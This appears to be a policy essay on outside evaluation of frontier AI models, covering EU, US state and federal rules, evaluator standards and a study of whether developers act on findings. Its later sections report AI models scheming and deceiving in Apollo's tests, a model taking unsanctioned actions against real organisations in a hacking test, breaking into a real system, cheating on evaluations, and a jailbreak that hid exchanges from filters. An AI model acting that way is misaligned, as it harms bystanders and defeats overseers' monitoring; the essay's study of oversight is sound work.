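The duty to involve outsiders comes from the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show it in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

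- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment.
- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception makes sense for minor updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison. Under the second, a developer could benefit from a half-hearted search. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, except that the developer chooses who qualifies.

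The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Experts appointed by the Commission would have authority that the developer cannot revoke, which METR lacks at Anthropic. But the Commission can evaluate a model only when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, so this power does not provide for a routine outside test before every release.

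### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and structure of those two laws. In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

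SB 53 requires such a developer to publish a safety framework, describe in it how it uses third parties, and follow it. With each new frontier model, the developer must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can lawfully report that they weren't involved at all, but if its framework promises outside testing of every model and it skips one, it has broken the law.

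According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature initially passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the law's safety requirements, including their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must explain any material deviations,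 assess the developer's internal controls, describe the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The statute requires both, although MINT Research describes the duty as covering only summaries. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. Illinois officials are also entitled only to the redacted version, so they may know no more than the public about what the developer removed.

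The law does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but free tokens or a joint sales business like the one Anthropic has with Accenture might not. The law also sets no limit on how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one developer.

A more basic weakness is that the auditor compares the developer's conduct largely with promises the developer wrote itself, which gives developers that expect audits a reason to promise less. For example, if Developer A's framework promises outside tests of every model but A arranges them for only nine out of ten, the auditor would have to report a deviation. If Developer B promises outside tests "where appropriate", a phrase the Frontier Model Forum also uses, and arranges none, the auditor might find that B complied.

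Even so, the Illinois audit improves on disclosure alone, because someone outside the company will check whether it did what it said. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The Trump administration opposes such state laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money over one.

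### Government access before release

American government testers had already been working with developers by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements in May. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a more formal process for models that could help with hacking. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

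1. National security agencies write a classified test of hacking ability and set a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks a participating developer for access to that model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.

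Participation is voluntary, and the order gives independent evaluators no role. The Federation objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres do not need developers' money, but they depend on the government, and some already work for the agencies whose standards they would check. They would therefore be better placed to find technical errors than to resist political pressure.

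The government has also kept the process secret. In August, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would soon become useless. But the government could disclose who took part, how long it had each model, and what kinds of abilities it tested without revealing the test questions.

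Critics and supporters disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement and contains no penalty for a developer that refuses access. However, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that OpenAI later limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A video published with Zimmermann's article reports that the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company added safeguards.

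The critics are right about the order's practical effect on the largest companies, because a developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will hesitate to refuse a request. But the order does not create a licence, since it does not legally require developers to get permission in advance, and nobody has shown that the government punished a refusal. A formal licensing system could at least give developers published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

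### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight and reports that the promised audits include external ones. It names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting.

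The accord's promise of external audits is firmer than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which did not require companies to involve outsiders. But there is no penalty for breaking the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

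A company could make its promise of external audits binding without waiting for the White House by writing them into its published safety framework. California could then penalise it under existing law for failing to carry them out. Readers can judge how seriously each signatory takes the accord by checking whether its framework now includes the audits.

### Licensed private verifiers

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a new kind of evaluator. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an early draft they released in June.

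The bill has two tiers of outside scrutiny. One would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would include a start-up that spends heavily before it earns much. The bill improves on the Illinois law by giving auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents, and by requiring developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redact for the public.

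Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The process would work as follows:

1. A firm applies to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, with a plan of its methods and its staff's qualifications.
2. The Under Secretary licenses the firm after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
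3. The developer hires a licensed firm, which can examine unredacted records, staff and systems.
4. At least every six months, the firm sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The report must disclose any important limits on its access.
5. If the firm finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

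The fourth step would prevent a developer from persuading the firm to soften a report before officials saw it. The fifth would give evaluators a way to reach someone who can stop a release, which they lack at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The standard that the firm must apply is much less satisfactory. The bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If *B* is the value of the benefits, *H* the harm from a catastrophe and *p* its probability, the model passes when

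*p* < *B* / *H*

If *B* were $100 billion and *H* were $10 trillion, the limit on *p* would be 1%. If the catastrophe would cost ten times as much, the limit would be 0.1%. No current test can measure the probability of a catastrophe that precisely. The formula also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and leaves a private firm to estimate how useful the model will be.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would counteract the temptation to please a paying client. But it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and officials would struggle to tell which ones mattered.

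Dangerous models could also fall outside the law because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would also bar states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the first federal audits would be due in early 2028, about when the Illinois audits are meant to start. A coalition of 26 state attorneys general wants federal oversight of safety testing but wants states to keep their powers, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney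 General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have let developers choose whether to seek certification from an approved private body. Certification would have helped them defend themselves in lawsuits over harm from their models. Legal protection may attract more developers than a voluntary pledge does, but it would also make it harder for victims to win their lawsuits when a certificate was mistaken. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy, rather than a private verifier, for testing before release.

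The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Outside evaluation | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Tests by independent evaluators, for signatories and with exceptions | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only | In force | $1 million per violation |
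| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government access for up to 30 days | In operation, voluntary | None |
| White House Accord | External audits | Voluntary | None |
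| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Bill | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| California SB 813 | Optional certification by private bodies | Proposal from the 2025–26 session, which has ended | None for declining certification |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

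The penalties differ more than the duties do. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue ignores an audit requirement for a year. Illinois could fine it $1 million if a court treated this as a single first violation, far less than a thorough audit might cost. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could reach $365 million. The EU could fine the developer up to $1.5 billion for breaching the EU's own rules.

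### Three standards for evaluators

Laws like the one in Illinois require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. Three documents from the past year or so are meant to fill different parts of this gap.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, even though companies could withdraw from that pilot without public notice. An evaluator can therefore use AEF-1 to show readers an arrangement's weaknesses without fixing all of them.

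In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum listed Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are evaluators, but a standard for access also needs developers to adopt it. An evaluator that insists on AEF-1 can lose work to a less demanding competitor. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only evaluations that meet the standard.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, explains how to run automated tests. According to the guide, evaluators should define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, inspect its questions, and check that the best models do not already score close to the maximum. They should then record every change they make to prompts or scoring, and compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. This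 comparison would reveal AI judges as unreliable as those in the network's Kiswahili tests.

The guide leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and models' tendencies, as well as studies of whether a model helps people do harm. These evaluations bear most directly on the catastrophes American laws describe, such as cyberattacks without human oversight or a model that evades control. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results.

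Brundage and colleagues address how much confidence a reader should have in an audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it offers | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; relies heavily on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
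| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels differ from the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues, which specify what an evaluator can reach. An auditor with deep access could give low assurance if it took the company's explanations on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. Findings from a yearly audit, as on the Illinois schedule, could be out of date for months before the next audit.

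The three documents would work best together. AEF-1 would set the conditions, the network's guide would set the method, and an assurance level would indicate the strength of the conclusion. None of the American state laws names any of them, so two Illinois auditors could both obey the law even if one interviewed dozens of staff and the other mainly read documents.

### Should evaluation be mandatory?

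One argument for a legal duty is that under voluntary arrangements, a developer decides who examines it, what they examine and when they stop, and the company with the most to hide can refuse altogether. A duty would also protect careful companies, because delaying a release for outside tests is much less of a disadvantage if competitors have to wait too.

The case against a legal mandate is that the science of evaluation is not ready. A law that prescribed particular tests could force evaluators to report results they don't trust. If Congress had required a time-horizon measurement in early 2026, METR would have had to submit a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust. Developers would train their models to pass the required tests, and the public might take a pass as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but warn that it could become a "checkbox exercise".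 New York City's narrow audits of hiring tools show that this can happen.

This is a good argument against writing specific tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring evaluation. A law can require developers to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, give them enough access and allow them to publish, while leaving the methods to evaluators and a regulator that can update them. Evaluators would also learn faster by examining every major developer than by waiting for invitations. The EU code comes fairly close to this. The FRONTIER Act gets the access and reporting right, but requires a judgment on whether risk is acceptable, which evaluators cannot yet support. For now, it would be better for the verifier to report the evidence and its limits, and for the government to make the decision.

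The harder practical problem is finding enough evaluators, which Illinois legislators considered before passing their law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes the House sponsor, identified as Didech, who was satisfied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. That is plausible for a compliance audit, since accountants know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but they have much less experience testing whether a model is hiding an ability.

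Both the EU code and the FRONTIER Act relax the requirement for outside evaluation when evaluators are scarce. The code excuses a developer that cannot find an evaluator. The bill gives existing developers a year to hire a verifier, and the year starts only once the government has licensed a verifier that can take on a client. These precautions are sensible, but if evaluators or officials were slow to start, developers would go unexamined.

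A rough calculation suggests that the number of experts needed is manageable if the duty covers only the largest companies. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or 28 person-weeks, to answer one broad question. If verifiers had to answer five such questions at each of five developers twice a year, they would need 1,400 person-weeks, or about 31 people working 45 weeks a year. The real number would be higher, because evaluators also have to design tests, manage security and train new staff, but even three times as many people would be fewer than 100. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would, however, exclude some of the best candidates.

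Subcontracting could bring in more academic and open-source experts. Brundage and colleagues recommend it when one organisation lacks some of the necessary expertise, and the FRONTIER Act would allow it if the licensed firm remained responsible for the whole assessment. A university biology department that could not audit a company could then run the tests on pathogens, provided it met the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

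## Do developers act on what evaluators find?

Most American rules on outside evaluation cover disclosure and audits, and let developers decide what to do about the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by four researchers, counts how often developers had publicly acted on evaluation results. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits.

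### How the researchers counted

The researchers collected reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, then narrowed down what they found.

| Step | Number | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings that may amount to a credible safety hazard | 211 | 19% |
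| Adverse findings that also met criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Significant findings with no adequate public response | 154 | 86% |

A finding was included among the 211 only if it was adverse, rested on evidence, and concerned a model or developer that the researchers could identify. It also had to involve a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks recognise, so companies cannot dismiss the list as dangers they never agreed to consider. But those frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, so the study provides little evidence about whether developers act on other findings, such as those of racial bias.

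The researchers wrote the criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to pick findings that suited a conclusion. They then looked for a response that was specific and proportionate to the finding. A response counted only if the company had documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

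Suppose a university team reports a jailbreak that gets a model to help make a nerve agent. Under this definition, the company's possible reactions would count as follows:

| What the company does | Counts as a response? |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and credits the team in its next system card | Yes |
| Blocks the attack and announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning the team | No |
| Blocks the attack and thanks the team in a private email | No |
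| States publicly that it takes the finding seriously | No |

The first three reactions protect the public equally well, but only the first lets anyone outside the company see that the finding led to the fix.

The researchers also documented that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), with binding action in only one case. This count probably misses some influence, because policymakers seldom name the test that persuaded them. For example, METR's *Updates* page lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks. A senator could vote for a bill because of that testimony without ever citing it.

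### How many fixes could the count have missed?

Developers have several reasons to fix a problem quietly. An announcement may draw attackers to older versions of the model, and crediting an evaluator may reveal a confidential project. A company may also not want to admit that it released something dangerous.

Let *u* be the share of the 154 apparently unanswered findings that developers did in fact address. The other 25 significant findings had an adequate public response, so the true rate of response is

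(25 + 154*u*) / 179

| Share of the 154 findings addressed without a qualifying public response | True rate of response |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 78% |

If developers quietly addressed 65 of the 154, or about 42%, they would have acted on most of the significant findings. That is quite possible, and nobody outside the companies can rule it out, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often developers ignore evaluators. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify.

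The sample also has gaps because it includes only published findings. If an evaluator reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before release, the finding may never be published, which would make developers look less responsive than they are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with an exit clause in its contract can keep adverse findings from being published. This can produce the opposite error. Developers also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

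A public response also does not prove that a fix worked. A company can document a new filter and credit the evaluator but still leave a similar attack open, as happened with the jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 86% matters most to people deciding whether to use a model. Someone who reads about a serious hazard usually cannot learn from the company whether the hazard has been dealt with. A competitor whose model may have the same flaw doesn't learn how to fix it, and the next evaluator may waste time testing for a problem that no longer exists.

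### Findings that led to changes

Some findings led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could combine these flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself to take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's filters. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

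A better-known case is harder to interpret. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that, when strongly encouraged to pursue a goal, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card that May and released a later version. Anthropic said the early version behaved this way largely because it was too willing to obey harmful instructions, and that further training had mitigated this problem.

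Developers deserve credit for publishing advice like this. Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo warned about, but that doesn't show the warning was the reason. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

Findings can also change how the evaluator works. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests.

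Anthropic announced changes of its own on 31 August, in response to this incident and three others in another evaluator's tests. It blamed poor operational security and two problems with its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but the incident showed that they could affect people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic published its detailed analysis of the nine runs on 23 October, eleven weeks after the Institute's report.

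Outside scrutiny can help even before an evaluator finds anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three incidents it reported in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious as these four.

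Anthropic might have noticed the missing transcripts anyway, but a company that has to hand over its records has a reason to check that they are complete. A count of developers' responses to evaluators' findings would not include this benefit, because METR had not yet made a finding.

In these cases, developers acted fastest when the evaluator found a specific flaw that engineers could fix without delaying a product for long. Findings about a model's general behaviour are harder to act on. In response to METR's finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI offered a possible explanation but no mitigation. The pattern is only suggestive, because companies chose to publicise these cases and probably prefer to publicise problems they have solved.

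### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer can also respond to criticism of its reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the company's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

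Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims, most of which fall under three arguments. The first is that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities. The second is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The third is that if they are misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about.

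In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples in the private version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public version would probably be more reassured than METR was.

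METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If risk is low because models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless the other two defences improve too. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in the report's limitations, where it notes that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The reviewers described the October review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could identify weak arguments but could not check whether Anthropic had described its monitoring correctly.

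METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the section on AI that automates research. Anthropic gave it the private version of the risk report and extensive other data. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November alongside METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

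These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a company that recognises a warning late has less time to prepare for the danger. Anthropic chose the threshold, judged whether its models had crossed it, and updated it between its February and August reports. An evaluator who disagrees can say so, but cannot make the company treat the threshold as crossed.

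METR had made similar criticisms of Anthropic's earlier reports:

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026, on automated research | Risk very low | Agreed, but found that the report did not adequately support this |
| October 2026, on misalignment | Risk low | Probably agreed, but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
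| November 2026, on automated research | Risk low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed the warning threshold |

Anthropic revised its earlier reports. METR's March 2026 review covers the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. METR also wrote two versions of its May review. In the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the support for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate. A developer can respond to criticism without resolving it, and revisions made during a review do not prove that the reviewer caused them.

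Anthropic's most useful response to METR's review of the August report would be to change the next report, which is due around February 2027 if Anthropic keeps to an interval of about six months. Readers could then check whether it offers better evidence that the safeguards work and explains why the July models had or had not crossed the threshold. Commenting on a draft of the review is a poor substitute, because comments can improve METR's text but not Anthropic's argument.

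Because METR has repeatedly agreed with the conclusions, a company can more easily put off such improvements. Anthropic can accurately report that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was low, but a reader who learns only that will miss METR's warning that its agreement depends mostly on what the models cannot yet do.

### What other overseers can require

Brundage and colleagues note that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with overseers of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those industries, could make developers respond more consistently. American practice in three of the industries shows how such mechanisms work:

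| | Drugs | Aviation | Banking | Most frontier AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trial data and can inspect factories | Accident investigators can subpoena evidence | Examiners can see a bank's internal records | The developer decides |
| Duty to respond | A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it | The transport department must answer safety recommendations within 90 days | Regulators can order a bank to correct unsafe practices | None |
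| Verification | The FDA can inspect again | Investigators judge whether the action taken is acceptable | Examiners check the bank's corrections | Only if the developer gives access again |
| Follow-up | The FDA can require more studies after approval | A recommendation stays open until investigators close it | Examinations recur | Depends on the next agreement |

The comparison is a little unfair to METR and Apollo Research, since most of these overseers are regulators with legal powers that nobody expects a non-profit to have. The European Commission has such powers over AI developers, and proposed American laws would create more.

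Aviation offers a closer parallel. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, the department must by law reply in writing. It must say whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part, or not at all, and give reasons for a refusal. The Board then tracks what happens.

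AI developers could promise the same in their contracts with evaluators without waiting for a law. For each significant finding, the developer would say within 90 days whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it or disagreed with the finding, and the evaluator would publish the reply. This would largely solve the problem that limits the Belfer Center study, because readers could tell an unannounced fix from a finding the company had ignored or rejected.

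A large developer could find the time to answer its share of significant findings from outsiders, even if a formal duty to respond doubled their number. The researchers identified 179 such findings over 42 months, or slightly more than four a month for the whole industry. Agreeing on which findings are significant would be harder, since evaluators would have an incentive to exaggerate and developers to minimise.

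A stronger objection is that a public reply could help attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed. Financial regulation offers a solution. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American body that inspects audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. A year would be too long for most flaws in AI models, because developers release new ones so often, but a shorter deadline could work. The developer would have a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and the evaluator could reply publicly if it didn't.

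Developers that are required to reply to evaluators' recommendations should not also be required to follow them. Evaluators make mistakes, and a developer may know that a test was broken or that another safeguard already covers the danger. A developer that disagrees should give its reasons, as OpenAI did when it rejected some recommendations on gpt-oss.

Someone also has to check the fixes. METR, for example, has not verified OpenAI's patches to the monitoring of its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators recommend a period for repairs and then assess whether the developer has adequately addressed their concerns. The evaluator could check a jailbreak fix by repeating the original attack and trying some variations. Checking a fix to monitoring would require access to the company's systems again, so the original contract should provide for a second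 visit.

Verifying a fix is harder for an AI model than for an aircraft part, which stays the same once an engineer has replaced it. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. Later training could undo a fix that an evaluator had confirmed. Developers should keep the evaluator's test, run it on each new version, and tell the evaluator if the problem returns.
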